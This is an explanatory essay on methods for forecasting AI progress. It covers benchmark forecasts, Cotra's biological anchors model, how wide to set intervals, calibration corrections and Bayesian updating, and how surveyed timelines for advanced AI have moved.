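Steinhardt's July 2022 forecast for the MATH benchmark is a better test of causal reasoning, because he wrote down his causes and later graded them. The forecast, in his post *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023*, came from a one-hour exercise with his research group. He predicted the best score on 30 June 2023, starting from the 50.3% that Google's Minerva had just reached.

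The group asked why Minerva had done well and what developers could still improve. Minerva wrote out its reasoning step by step, which is called chain of thought. It also produced many solutions to each problem and chose the most common answer, which added nearly 17 points. When a smaller version made 256 attempts at each problem, at least one attempt was fully correct on at least 68% of the problems, 25 points better than choosing the most common answer. A better way of choosing could therefore add up to 25 points, and Steinhardt found a gain of 8 points easy to imagine.

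He estimated other gains by comparison. Making the model 8.7 times as large had added 7 points. Training it more efficiently seemed to help about as much as making it four times as large, so he guessed that more efficient training would add 4 points.

The table compares his list with the breakdown he gave a year later in *AI forecasting two years in*:

| Source of improvement | Points forecast in July 2022 | Points he credited in 2023 |
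|---|---|---|
| Better choice among many answers | 8, possibly 25 | 0 |
| Further training on more mathematics | about 5 | −1 |
| Better chain of thought | 3–5, possibly 10 | 8 |
| More efficiently trained model | 4, if anyone paid for it | 4 |
| Larger model | about 2, if anyone built it | 5 |
| More general training data | not listed | 2 |

Steinhardt allowed for the chance that some improvements on his list wouldn't happen, instead of simply adding them all up. If a large organisation tried to raise the score, he expected a median gain of 21 points, with a 25% chance of less than 14 and a 20% chance of more than 28.

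He also considered the possibility that nobody would make progress. Leading language-model papers had come out at about 1.7 a year, and he guessed 1.1 a year for major papers on mathematics. If papers arrive at random at those rates, the chances of a year with none are 18% and 33%. If these were independent, both would happen 6% of the time, but a quiet year for language models would probably also be a quiet year for mathematics. Developers might also fail to test a new model on MATH. He settled on a 12% chance of no significant progress.

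Then he looked at the trend. The best score had risen by about 2.9 points a month since March 2021. At that rate, it would reach 85% by the deadline. On other benchmarks, progress had usually slowed after an early jump, so he assumed 60% of that rate and got 71%. His list of causes gave the same median. He moved slightly towards the Metaculus forecast of 74% and chose 73%.

The 69.6% result came from a version of GPT-4 that researchers had trained further on mathematics. Steinhardt judged his reasoning "good but not great". He had listed most of the sources of improvement and given them plausible sizes. He had forgotten that larger models usually get more training data, and that a new model can be worse in some respects. The researchers had given GPT-4 only 1.5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of extra mathematics, compared with Minerva's 26 billion.

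Two other items turned out differently from what he had in mind. The same researchers found a better way to choose among answers, which added about 10 points, but they had trained it on data that the forecasting question didn't allow. He had also expected chain of thought to improve through changes in how people use a finished model. He now thinks most of that gain came from training GPT-4 on its own correct solutions, which the researchers did only to make the format consistent.

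His breakdown is partly guesswork. He based the 8 points for chain of thought on a similar technique that raised scores on another benchmark from 74% to 82%, and his figures add up to 18 points although the two published scores are 19.3 points apart. Still, the table shows that the forecast worked because its errors on individual items mostly cancelled out. The gains he found easiest to imagine included 8 points too many for choosing among answers and 6 too many for extra mathematics, but 9 too few for the other items. They add up to about 23 points, only 5 more than he later credited.

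Steinhardt's main lesson was to leave room for "other" causes. By his count, 2 of the 19 points gained came from a source he hadn't listed. If training on the model's own solutions also counts as unforeseen, the total rises to 10. Companies may also use techniques they never publish, or fail to make obvious improvements because nobody has got around to it. So a forecaster should give "other" its own range, including negative values.

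### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, published a much more ambitious causal model, known as biological anchors. She wanted to forecast transformative AI, which would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her model compares the computation needed to train such a system with the computation developers can afford, and it allows for better algorithms that get more out of each calculation. Effective compute is the amount of computation multiplied by this efficiency. If it grows at a steady rate:

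years remaining = log(compute needed / compute used today) / log(yearly growth factor of effective compute)

Nobody knew how much computation was needed, so Cotra made several guesses from biology and took a weighted average. One was the computation done by the nervous systems of all animals throughout evolution. Others started from the human brain and varied how far ahead the AI system would have to plan, from seconds to years. She gave transformative AI a 10% chance by 2031, a 50% chance by 2052 and almost an 80% chance by 2100.

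Alexander's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors*, compares Cotra's inputs with later Epoch AI data compiled by John Crox. Cotra expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. She was close on how much companies would spend and how quickly computation would get cheaper. But she left out the growing length of training runs and badly underestimated algorithmic progress, expecting efficiency to improve by 30% a year when it improved by 200%.

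A simplified version of her model shows how much each error mattered. Alexander puts the distance to cover at about twelve factors of ten. Starting in 2020 with constant growth gives:

| Inputs | Growth in computation per year | Growth in efficiency per year | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's | 2.8× | 1.3× | 2042 |
| Computation corrected | 3.6× | 1.3× | 2038 |
| Efficiency corrected | 2.8× | 3.0× | 2033 |
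| Both corrected | 3.6× | 3.0× | 2032 |

These dates leave out the spread of her guesses and any slowdown in growth, so the first date is earlier than her real median. Correcting the efficiency estimate alone removes most of the error.

Cotra based her efficiency estimate mainly on Hernandez and Brown's study of how much computation image classifiers needed to match AlexNet, a well-known system from 2012. By 2019, classifiers needed 44 times less, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. Cotra thought progress towards transformative AI would be slower, because researchers couldn't work on that goal directly and might have to solve several separate problems. Efficiency growth of 30% a year halves the requirement about every 32 months, while the later figure of threefold growth halves it in under eight months.

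Matching AlexNet turned out to be a poor guide to algorithmic progress. Later research found that such progress can look ten times as fast on hard tasks as on easy ones, where researchers have already made the simple improvements. Cotra had said that she spent less time on this input than on any other and that some readers would want to adjust it in the opposite direction.

None of this shows that 2052 is wrong, since nobody has agreed that transformative AI has arrived. When Crox put the newer figures into an updated version of the model, it gave 2030, which Alexander notes is in line with current opinion. The evidence against Cotra's growth rates is much stronger than the evidence against her date. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* also reports that models become three times cheaper to develop each year, but this isn't an independent check because the retrospective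 also relies on Epoch AI's data.

### How errors multiply

Steinhardt added his inputs, so a gain he overestimated could offset one he underestimated by the same number of points. Cotra multiplied hers. Suppose a forecaster multiplies three inputs, each uncertain by a factor of 3 in either direction. On a logarithmic scale each has a standard deviation of ln 3, or 1.10, so if the errors are independent:

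standard deviation of the product = √(1.10² + 1.10² + 1.10²) = 1.90

The product is then uncertain by a factor of e^1.90, or about 6.7. If the three errors always move together, it is uncertain by a factor of 3 × 3 × 3, or 27. With a correlation of 0.5 between each pair, the factor is about 15.

An error in the amount of computation needed changes the forecast date little. If effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, an error of a factor of 27 moves the date by only 17 months. An error in the growth rate matters far more because it compounds every year. Cotra's estimate of annual efficiency growth was too low by a factor of 2.3, which becomes a factor of about 150 after six years and 4,300 after ten.

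That explains why her guesses from biology, which attracted most of the criticism, mattered so little. Alexander reports that the result barely changes if one keeps only the guess based on the human brain with a planning horizon of hours to days. The highest and lowest guesses cancelled out, and he can't tell whether this came from good method or luck.

He also says that Cotra's smaller errors were all in the same direction. One cause may explain several of them, since an investment boom pays for more chips, longer training runs and more researchers at once. A forecaster who treats such inputs as independent will make her interval too narrow.

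Two critics noticed the weak point early. The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that Cotra's model, though complicated, depended on one or two numbers. He thought Moore's law was the most important, but he also pointed out how little evidence she had for the efficiency estimate. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, objected that the model used single values for its growth rates instead of distributions. In the simplified calculation, efficiency growth of 1.3-fold a year gives a date of 2042, and 3-fold a year gives 2033. Including that range would have made an early date look much less surprising.

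### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, rejected the whole method because he saw no reason to think that the amount of computation in brains or evolution would show how much an AI system needs. He also expected a new approach to AI that nobody could describe as a steady improvement in efficiency. More money and effort couldn't have produced an aeroplane in 1900, but by 1920 engineers knew how to build one.

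Defenders of Cotra's report replied at the time that much of Yudkowsky's critique targeted assumptions she hadn't made. Alexander adds that no new approach of the kind Yudkowsky had in mind appeared by early 2026. The biggest change since the report was that developers began letting models use much more computation while answering, and Alexander doesn't think that counts. Effective compute has remained a useful measure.

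But Yudkowsky also argued that 2050 was too late. If existing methods were going to take that long, he thought, researchers would probably find better ones first. AI could arrive early through existing methods or through better ones, and Cotra had modelled only the first. Alexander thinks Yudkowsky was basically right, even though progress came from existing methods. The argument is a good reason to give early dates more probability, but it provides no estimate of how much more.

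### Thought experiments as another anchor

In *Thought Experiments Provide a Third Anchor* (January 2022), Steinhardt also argued that AI systems often gain new abilities simply by getting larger, so people who extend existing trends will miss some of what is coming. He recommends comparing future systems with several "anchors", meaning things they might resemble. One anchor is present systems. Another is humans, since future systems will presumably learn to do what people do well and AI still does badly.

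Steinhardt's third anchor is the thought experiment, such as asking what a perfect optimiser would do in a given situation. In one he particularly likes, an AI agent does most of its learning while working on a task instead of during training. He thought this would probably happen once agents worked for longer periods. Their behaviour might then depend less on how developers had trained them and more on whatever drives they happened to have, and the change could come suddenly.

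The first part of Steinhardt's thought experiment has partly come true. Agents now work on much longer tasks, and *Two kinds of test-time scaling* (Tillman, 2026) reports that some models keep improving when they use far more computation on a task than they ever used per task in training. This doesn't show that they are learning in the way Steinhardt described, or that training now has less influence on their behaviour, and his most worrying prediction remains untested.

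In *Anchor Weights for ML*, Steinhardt gives his anchors rough weights: 4 for present systems, 3 for complex systems such as brains and economies, and 2 for thought experiments. He thinks nobody can justify weighting present systems five times as heavily as thought experiments, or the reverse. One reader objected that such weights mean little without a specific question, and Steinhardt agreed that they depend on the question.

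He also admits that thought experiments tend to get the details wrong. Early ones featured a single AI system far more powerful than any other technology, while he expects many systems with a wide range of abilities. Forecasters can use thought experiments to find possibilities that belong under "other", but they need different evidence to estimate when those possibilities might occur.

### When to override a trend

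If there is no trend, forecasters have to rely on a causal model, and their intervals should usually be very wide. Deciding which to rely on is harder when a usable trend and a causal argument disagree.

Steinhardt was right to forecast a lower score on the MATH benchmark than the 85% the trend implied. Most of the past rise came from one model, whose training data already included most of the mathematics on arXiv, a large online collection of scientific papers. He could also use published experiments to estimate the remaining gains, and progress on other benchmarks had slowed after similar jumps. His first estimate of 71% was within two points of the result.

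Cotra also overrode a measured rate when she raised the halving time from 16 months to about 32. Her reasons were plausible, but nobody had measured the size of the effects she cited, and an argument for a shorter halving time turned out to matter more. She would have done better to keep the measured rate near the middle of a wide range.

A forecaster should override a trend when she can identify a cause that will change it before her forecast date and can estimate the size of the effect from data. The clearest example of such a cause is a known limit. If she has only a plausible causal argument, she should treat it as one possibility among several. Suppose the trend implies a 5% chance that an AI system will pass some test next year, and a causal argument implies 60%. If she gives the argument a 25% chance of being right, her forecast should be 0.75 × 5% + 0.25 × 60%, or about 19%.

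Causal models have another advantage for distant events such as AGI, because forecasters can check the inputs long before the event. With only two more years of data than Cotra, Hobbhahn correctly guessed that algorithms would improve faster than she expected.

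## Setting intervals wide enough

A forecaster who chooses the right trend and gets the median almost exactly right can still be surprised if her interval is too narrow. For example, in a tournament that Open Philanthropy commissioned from Metaculus, forecasters predicted what the best score on COCO, a benchmark for detecting objects in images, would be in June 2021. They expected almost no change, with a median of 57.36 and half of the probability between 57.32 and 57.61. Then a new paper raised the best score to 58.70. The median was only about 2% too low, but the result fell at the 97th percentile of their forecast.

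*Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) covers the 69 of the tournament's 111 questions that had resolved by June 2023. When forecasters expected too much progress, the result was more likely to fall below their 10th percentile than between their 10th and 50th. If the forecasts had been calibrated, only one in five of the results below the median would have been that low. Either intervals that were too narrow or medians that were far too high on some subjects could explain this.

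In *You should forecast the future of AI* (2024), the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini asked readers of his website about 30 questions on AI in 2027 and 2030, such as whether they would be able to buy a robot that does laundry. He asked for a probability on half of the questions and, on the other half, for a range that the reader was 90% sure would contain the answer.

When Carlini (2025), in *AI forecasting retrospective*, went through the answers that February, it was too early to grade any of them, but he could already see that many of the readers' ranges had to be wrong. One question asked what percentage of the other participants the best AI system would beat in a programming contest. The ranges were so narrow, and disagreed so much, that at most half could contain the answer, whatever it turned out to be. Any reader could have guaranteed a correct answer by giving a range of 0–100%.

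Carlini found the same overconfidence on every question, both among people who expect AGI soon and among those who dismiss language models. He added that OpenAI's o3 probably already scored above 90% in programming contests. If so, every range on that question that ended below 90% was too low.

Experts on AI also set their intervals too narrow. Steinhardt and the experts in the XPT had almost the same median forecast for the best MATH score in 2024, 80.7% and 80%, but his 95th percentile was 97.5% and theirs was 95%. In mid-2023 he checked both against Metaculus's newer forecast, which gave a 15% chance that the score would pass the experts' 95th percentile and a 7% chance that it would pass his. For a well-calibrated 95th percentile, that chance should be 5%. Metaculus had an extra year of data, but its forecast was only a stand-in for the actual result. Steinhardt thinks he did better mainly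 because he had practised calibration, and that most novices underestimate how wide a 95% interval needs to be.

Hypermind's cap on the standard deviation kept some forecasters in Steinhardt's contest from entering intervals as wide as they wanted. Eli Lifland, a participant, wrote in a comment on *AI forecasting one year in* that without the cap there was perhaps a 40% chance that his 90% interval for MMLU would have contained the result. On MATH he hadn't reached the cap, but he would have given high scores more weight if he could have combined several distributions, as Metaculus allows. Even then, he thought the result would very probably have been above his 95th percentile. A forecaster who runs into a limit like this should record her full distribution elsewhere, so that she can later tell her own errors from those caused by the limit.

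### Building the tails from named possibilities

Many people set an interval by adding a margin on either side of the median. It is usually better to list the different ways things could go, make a forecast for each and give each a weight, with the weights adding up to 1:

P(result) = w₁P₁ + w₂P₂ + w₃P₃ + …

Each tail of the combined forecast then comes from something specific, and other people can argue about its weight.

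Steinhardt did this informally in *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023*. For MMLU, he gave an 18% chance that nobody would publish a new leading language model, in which case the score would probably stay below about 74%, so he put his 18th percentile there. He set his 75th percentile at 89%, the score he expected if progress didn't slow down. For MATH, he used a 12% chance of no significant progress to set the low end, and his final 80% interval ran from 55% to 90%. Both results fell well inside his intervals.

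The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, combines models more formally. For its *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), each author weighted three ways of anchoring the group's model of when AI will automate coding, and the model combined them into one forecast.

Cotra's forecast for 2026 shows how this method can help. In mid-January, her median forecast for the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th of about 40. If her distribution was bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, this implies about a 1% chance of a horizon above 100 hours. Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, she guessed that the horizon would be over 100 hours by December, if anyone could still measure it.

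Suppose another forecaster had started in January from a horizon of 5 hours and considered four possibilities:

| What happens in 2026 | Weight | Median | Standard deviation | Chance of more than 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no change | 10% | 6 hours | factor of 1.2 | 0% |
| Old trend (doubling every 7 months) | 40% | 16 hours | factor of 2 | 0.4% |
| New trend (doubling every 4 months) | 40% | 40 hours | factor of 2 | 9% |
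| A break, such as a much better training method | 10% | 150 hours | factor of 3 | 64% |

The combined median is 25 hours, almost the same as Cotra's. But the 20th and 80th percentiles are about 10 and 61 hours, and the chance of more than 100 hours is 10%. More than half of that 10% comes from the break.

These weights are easy to choose in hindsight but harder to justify in advance, especially the weight of the break. Past jumps can help with setting it. One reader of *AI forecasting one year in* suggested checking how fast scores usually rise after a benchmark's release. On LAMBADA, an earlier language benchmark, the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year, much like the later jump on MATH. The reader thought even a score of 80% on MATH had deserved more than a 5% chance, but admitted that this was easier to say afterwards.

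### Reserving probability for causes nobody has listed

However long the list of possibilities is, something may happen that isn't on it. A forecaster can set aside a fixed probability r for this and give it a very wide distribution of its own:

final forecast = (1 − r) × forecast from listed causes + r × very wide forecast

Suppose that in mid-2021 a forecaster considers only the causes she has listed and estimates a 0.1% chance that the best MATH score will pass 50% within a year. She then reserves 10% of her probability for unlisted causes and spreads it evenly over all scores from 7% to 100%. A little over half of the reserve lies above 50%, so her estimate rises to about 5.5%. If the score does pass 50%, her log penalty is 2.9 instead of 6.9. If the score instead turns out as she predicted from her listed causes, the reserve adds at most 0.11 to her penalty. The reserve therefore lowers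 her average penalty if such jumps happen more than about once in 40 forecasts.

She can estimate r from her own record. If an unlisted cause decided k of her last n results, Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for estimating a probability from a few cases, gives:

r = (k + 1) / (n + 2)

With ten past results, this gives 8% if an unlisted cause decided none of them and 17% if it decided one. The formula never gives zero, which is sensible after so few cases.

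The reserve shouldn't all go to fast progress. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Lifland explains that his median date for an AI system that codes better than the best humans was 2030, later than his model's. He had allowed for the chance that the model rested on a confusion, used a poor framework or left something out, and other methods also pointed to later dates. By January 2026, his median for automated coding was about a year and a half later than the model's, but his median for AI that outperforms top experts in every field was about a year and a half earlier. He chose the earlier date because the model left out the automation of hardware research and of the wider economy. Once a forecaster can name a missing cause like this, she should take it out of the reserve and forecast it separately.

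### Correcting intervals from past results

A forecaster who has recorded the percentile of her forecast at which each past result fell can use that record to correct her next forecast. She looks for the shift and stretch of her past forecasts that would have spread those percentiles evenly, then adjusts the new forecast in the same way.

Here are ten invented results, before and after such a correction:

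| Result | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded percentile | 3 | 20 | 45 | 60 | 75 | 88 | 94 | 97 | 98 | 99 |
| Corrected percentile | 3 | 13 | 27 | 37 | 49 | 63 | 73 | 81 | 84 | 88 |

Only five of the ten results fell inside her 80% intervals, and seven were above her median. To find the correction, she converts each percentile to a standard score, the number of standard deviations above or below the median in a bell-shaped distribution. The 50th percentile becomes 0, the 84th about 1 and the 3rd about −1.9. Her ten scores have a mean of 0.71 and a standard deviation of 1.36. If her forecasts had been calibrated, these would be close to 0 and 1. So for the next forecast:

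new median = old median + 0.71 × old standard deviation

new standard deviation = 1.36 × old standard deviation

Suppose her next time-horizon forecast has a median of 30 hours and a standard deviation of a factor of two, which gives an 80% interval of 12–73 hours. Applying the correction on the logarithmic scale moves the median to 49 hours and widens the interval to 15–164 hours.

The corrected percentiles look good partly because she fitted the correction to the same ten results, so she needs new results to find out whether it works. There is some evidence that such corrections help AI forecasters. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 analyses of forecasting bots, lists calibration after the forecast among the adjustments worth making. The bots may need it, since in *QuantSightBench*, a test of language models' intervals for numerical questions, every model was overconfident and none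 reached the target coverage.

Ten results may justify much less than they seem to. If they are independent, a calibrated forecaster would get a mean score of 0.71 or higher only about 1% of the time. But suppose a general jump in AI tends to push many results up together, so that the correlation ρ between each pair of errors is 0.5. For measuring bias, n such results are then worth only this many independent ones:

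n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ) = 10 / 5.5 = 1.8

If the correlation is 0.5, a calibrated forecaster would get a mean that high about 17% of the time. That correlation is an assumption, and the true one may be lower.

Correlation also makes the stretch misleading. When one jump moves ten results together, they stay close to each other even if they are all far from the median. With a correlation of 0.5, a calibrated forecaster's ten scores would typically have a standard deviation of only about 0.7, and applying the stretch would make her intervals 30% narrower. She should therefore be very reluctant to narrow her intervals after one good year.

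For the shift, she can apply only part of the correction:

share to apply = m / (m + k)

Here m is the number of independent results her record is equivalent to, and k is how many she would need before trusting the record as much as her own judgement. If she sets k at 10 and the results are independent, she applies half of the shift, which moves her median from 30 to 38 hours. If the results have a correlation of 0.5, she applies 15% of the shift, which moves her median only to 32 hours.

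### What unnecessary width costs

Judging forecasters only by how many of their intervals contain the result is a poor test, because the widest interval always scores best. Carlini's readers could have avoided every failure by answering 0–100%. Very wide intervals can still be useful, even though a forecast of 15 to 164 hours seems to give little information.

The log score doesn't have this problem. For a quantity such as a benchmark score, it uses the probability density at the result, which is roughly the probability per point. If a forecaster spreads her probability over more values, she has less to give to the ones that are likely. For a bell-shaped forecast with the right median but c times the right standard deviation, the expected extra penalty is:

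ln c + 1/(2c²) − 1/2

| Width compared with the right width | One-third | Half | Right | Double | Triple | Ten times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra log penalty per forecast | 2.90 | 0.81 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.65 | 1.81 |

A forecaster who isn't sure how wide to make an interval should lean towards wider, because halving the right width brings a larger average penalty than doubling it, and the difference grows with larger errors in width. Making an interval far too wide is still a serious mistake. At ten times the right width, the average penalty is the same as for giving each result about one-sixth of the right probability.

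She shouldn't assign probability to impossible values, though. Some respondents to AI Digest's survey forecast RE-Bench scores above 1.82, although Epoch AI estimates, using information given in the survey, that 1.82 is the highest possible score.

### When the median is the problem

Widening an interval only partly makes up for a biased median. Suppose a forecaster's intervals have the right width but her medians are 1.5 standard deviations too low. Her expected extra log penalty is 1.13 per forecast. Widening her intervals by the optimal factor of 1.8 reduces it to 0.59, while correcting her medians would remove it.

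In the example with ten results, widening alone would give an interval of about 8 to 111 hours, compared with 15 to 164 after the full correction. The widened interval would include low values that she has little reason to expect, given her record, and leave out high values that she does have reason to expect. Seven of her ten past results would still be above the median forecast.

Shifting an interval is riskier than widening it, because the right direction depends on the subject. Forecasters in the Open Philanthropy tournament underestimated progress on benchmarks but expected far too much on other questions. In *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), Cotra checked in August how AI was doing on the tasks she had set in January. Mathematics was well ahead of her forecasts and video games somewhat ahead, while video-making and organising events were roughly on track. Her overall estimate, that milestones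 were arriving 30–50% faster than she had predicted, averages over these differences.

Other people's errors are a poor guide to how far a forecaster should shift her own forecasts. *2025 in AI predictions* found that the predictions it collected about 2025 mostly overestimated progress, but it also notes that people who make notable predictions about the near future are more likely to expect impressive results. A forecaster who didn't make those predictions has no reason to lower her own. She needs a record of her own forecasts on the same subject, preferably from several years. Until she has one, it is safer to widen her intervals than to guess at a shift.

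## How far to move after new evidence

A forecaster who has set her medians and intervals still has to decide how far to change them when a new result arrives. Bayes' rule gives the answer, provided she can say how probable the result was under each possibility she is considering. For any two possibilities:

odds after the result = odds before it × likelihood ratio

Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance that AI progress over the next few years will be slow, a 30% chance that it will be on trend and a 10% chance that it will be fast. A new model then gets a benchmark score that had a 5% chance if progress is slow, 20% if it is on trend and 40% if it is fast. The score is eight times as likely under fast progress as under slow progress, so the odds of fast against slow progress rise from 1:6 to 8:6, and fast progress is now more likely than slow.

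To update all three at once, she multiplies each probability by the chance of the result and divides by the total:

| Progress | Before | Chance of the result | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 60% | 5% | 3% | 23% |
| On trend | 30% | 20% | 6% | 46% |
| Fast | 10% | 40% | 4% | 31% |
| Total | 100% | | 13% | 100% |

She gave the result a 13% chance in advance. It was a fairly ordinary surprise, but it triples the probability of fast progress.

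The size of the update depends on the chances in the third column, which people can easily disagree about. For example, the developer may have trained the model on very similar problems, which could happen at any rate of progress. If this possibility adds ten percentage points to each chance, the chances become 15%, 30% and 50%, and the probability of fast progress rises only to 22%. She should write the chances down before the result comes out, because afterwards it is tempting to decide that she had half expected it.

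### Changing one forecast and leaving the rest

A common mistake is to raise the forecast for the benchmark that produced the surprise and change nothing else. Suppose the forecaster has also predicted whether AI will pass a robotics test next year, with a 5% chance under slow progress, 25% on trend and 60% under fast progress. Before the surprising score, her overall forecast was 16.5%. With the new weights it should be 31%, although she has learned nothing about robotics directly. (If she thinks robotics progresses at its own rate, the three chances should be closer together, and the forecast will move less.)

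If she doesn't update her belief about the overall rate of progress, she will keep giving a 13% chance to surprises like the first one. Updating properly raises that chance to 23%. If a second surprise happens, her probability of fast progress rises to 54% and her probability of slow progress falls to 5%, so two moderate surprises are enough to reverse her original view.

She can also go wrong by counting the same news several times. If one new model does unexpectedly well on three benchmarks and she applies the eightfold likelihood ratio to each, her odds of fast against slow progress reach 85 to 1. Multiplying the ratios this way is correct only if the three scores are independent once the rate of progress is known, and scores from one model hardly ever are.

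The LEAP panel's forecasts from spring 2026 may contain the first mistake. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. If the horizon kept doubling at the rate this implies, about every seven months, it would reach eight hours around September 2027, but the median expert forecast 2030. The median superforecaster forecast 2028.

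The experts may have had reasons to expect a slowdown, and the two medians may come from different people. But people who had raised their forecast for the end of the year without reconsidering how fast horizons grow would give the same answers. Before the survey closed, METR had already measured a horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes.

### Why a forecaster cannot expect to move one way on average

In the example, there was an 87% chance that the surprising score would not happen. Fast progress would then have fallen from 10% to 6.9%. Averaging over both cases gives:

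0.13 × 30.8% + 0.87 × 6.9% = 10%

This equals her starting probability, as it must, because her probability today is the average of the probabilities she might hold tomorrow, weighted by how likely she is to hold each one. If she expected that average to be 15%, she would already have reason to say 15%.

In 2023 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith described a pattern he had seen in other people and in himself. A system such as GPT-4 comes out, people try it, and many become much more worried that advanced AI will cause a catastrophe. Their reaction makes sense if the system is better than they expected. But someone who already expects the next system to be much better, and expects to be more worried when they see it, should be more worried now.

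Carlsmith made this mistake. In 2021 he put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that developers would build the kind of system that could cause one at 65%. These imply a risk of only about 8% if such systems exist. When he imagined facing them, he expected to be more worried than that, and he soon more than doubled his 5% estimate. He thinks he had accepted the argument in the abstract while part of him still expected life to go on as normal.

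A forecaster can use the same reasoning to check a date for AGI. Suppose her average date is 2045. She thinks there is a 70% chance that current trends will continue for two more years, and that if they do, her average will move to 2033. To be consistent, she would have to move it to 2073 if the trends don't continue. If she can't imagine reacting so strongly to a slowdown, 2045 is too late, or she is overestimating how much she would learn from two more years of progress.

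The argument works only if the forecaster trusts her later judgement. A person with a fear of flying knows that her estimate of the crash risk will jump once she is on the plane, but that is no reason to raise it beforehand. On AI, Carlsmith tends to trust his future self, who will have seen much more evidence, but he admits that this is a judgement call.

Carlsmith points out that a rational person can sometimes predict the direction of her next change of mind, because only the average change, weighted by probability, has to be zero. He imagines being 80% sure that GPT-6 will be "scary smart". If it is, he would put the chance of catastrophe at 50%, and if it isn't, at 10%, so his estimate beforehand should be 42%. He then has an 80% chance of moving up by 8 points and a 20% chance of moving down by 32, which average to zero.

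A forecaster may reasonably expect to become slightly more worried each year that AI progress continues, as long as she would become much less worried if it stopped. But Carlsmith notes that nobody should think there is more than a 50% chance that her probability will later double, or more than a 10% chance that it will rise tenfold. Someone who puts AGI by 2030 at 2% should therefore think it at least 80% likely that her estimate will never reach 10%.

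None of this is a reason to move slowly. If a forecaster said 0.1% last year and the evidence now supports 10%, Carlsmith advises admitting the mistake and saying 10%. The old estimate implied that the forecaster would almost certainly never reach 10%, but the fault lies with that estimate. Carlsmith suspects that embarrassment and group loyalty hold people back more than any wish to be consistent.

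### Measuring whether people move too much or too little

It is hard to judge a single revision, since one has to know what the evidence was worth. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, found a way to check many revisions together without knowing what evidence anyone saw. They define two quantities for a yes-or-no question, where p is the forecast probability:

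movement = the sum of (new p − old p)² over all revisions

uncertainty = p × (1 − p)

For a rational forecaster, the expected movement over any period equals the expected fall in uncertainty. Uncertainty is zero once the answer is known, so the total movement she should expect over the life of a question is p(1 − p), where p is her first forecast.

Augenblick and Rabin illustrate this with two coin tosses. Before the first toss, the chance of two heads is 25%, so the initial uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75, or 0.1875. If the first coin lands tails, the probability drops to zero and stays there, for a total movement of 0.0625. If it lands heads, the probability rises to 50% and then goes to either 0% or 100%, for a total movement of 0.3125. The two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 0.1875, the same as the initial uncertainty.

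The proof is short. When a probability goes from a to b, the movement minus the fall in uncertainty is:

(b − a)² − [a(1 − a) − b(1 − b)] = (2a − 1)(a − b)

A rational forecaster's next probability, b, equals a on average, so the right-hand side averages zero. It is positive when a forecast moves towards 50% and negative when the forecast moves away. People who repeatedly become confident and then have to back down will therefore show too much movement.

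Suppose a forecaster starts at 50% and receives a report that is right 80% of the time. The forecaster should move to 80% if the report is positive and to 20% if it is negative.

| Forecast after the report | Movement on the report | Average movement on learning the answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% or 40% (under-reaction) | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| 80% or 20% (correct) | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
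| 90% or 10% (over-reaction) | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.33 |

Only the correct response gives a total of 0.25, which is the initial uncertainty. The forecaster who under-reacts makes a larger correction at the end, but it doesn't fully make up for the movement she missed earlier.

People can also update too much because they neglect what they knew before the latest news, or too little because confirmation bias leads them to give their existing view too much weight.

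Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to 3,408 volunteers who forecast 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. Their forecasts moved 20% more than their uncertainty fell. Moving too much seems to be a lasting trait, because volunteers who did it in the first half of a year tended to do it in the second half too. Among people who revised often, the correlation between the two halves was 0.71.

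Random error in the answers would also add movement. But to explain all the excess movement, the error would need a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points for forecasts near 50%, which Augenblick and Rabin find implausible. The organisers paid the volunteers for taking part, not for accuracy, so people with more at stake might do better. Prices on the betting exchange Betfair moved only about 5% too much during sports matches, and about 1% too much when very small bets were excluded. A baseball website's algorithm moved about 7% too little.

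These results don't support the idea that forecasters are generally slow to change their minds, though they may be slow to do so about AI. In experiments and in data from betting and financial markets, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence. People who follow AI see weak evidence almost every day, in demonstrations, rumours and small gains on benchmarks, but strong evidence, such as the jump on MATH in 2022, is much rarer. If the finding carries over, AI forecasters may change their minds too often in ordinary weeks and not move far enough when something important happens, but neither study tested forecasts of AI.

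### How published dates for advanced AI have moved

AI Impacts has run the longest series of surveys asking researchers when machines will outperform humans at every task. The median date was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2060 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. It hardly moved between 2016 and 2022, even though language models improved greatly in those years. It then moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and ChatGPT came out in that interval.

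That looks like under-reaction followed by a sudden correction, but there are other explanations. The surveys reached largely different people, so some of the change may reflect who answered. Small differences in the question can also change forecasts more than years of news. In the 2023 survey, the date for full automation of labour was 69 years later than the date for machines that outperform humans at every task.

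Metaculus has kept its criteria for "weakly general" AI fixed, although its forecasters change over time. The median forecast is now August 2028, almost a year later than before, so not every forecast series has moved earlier.

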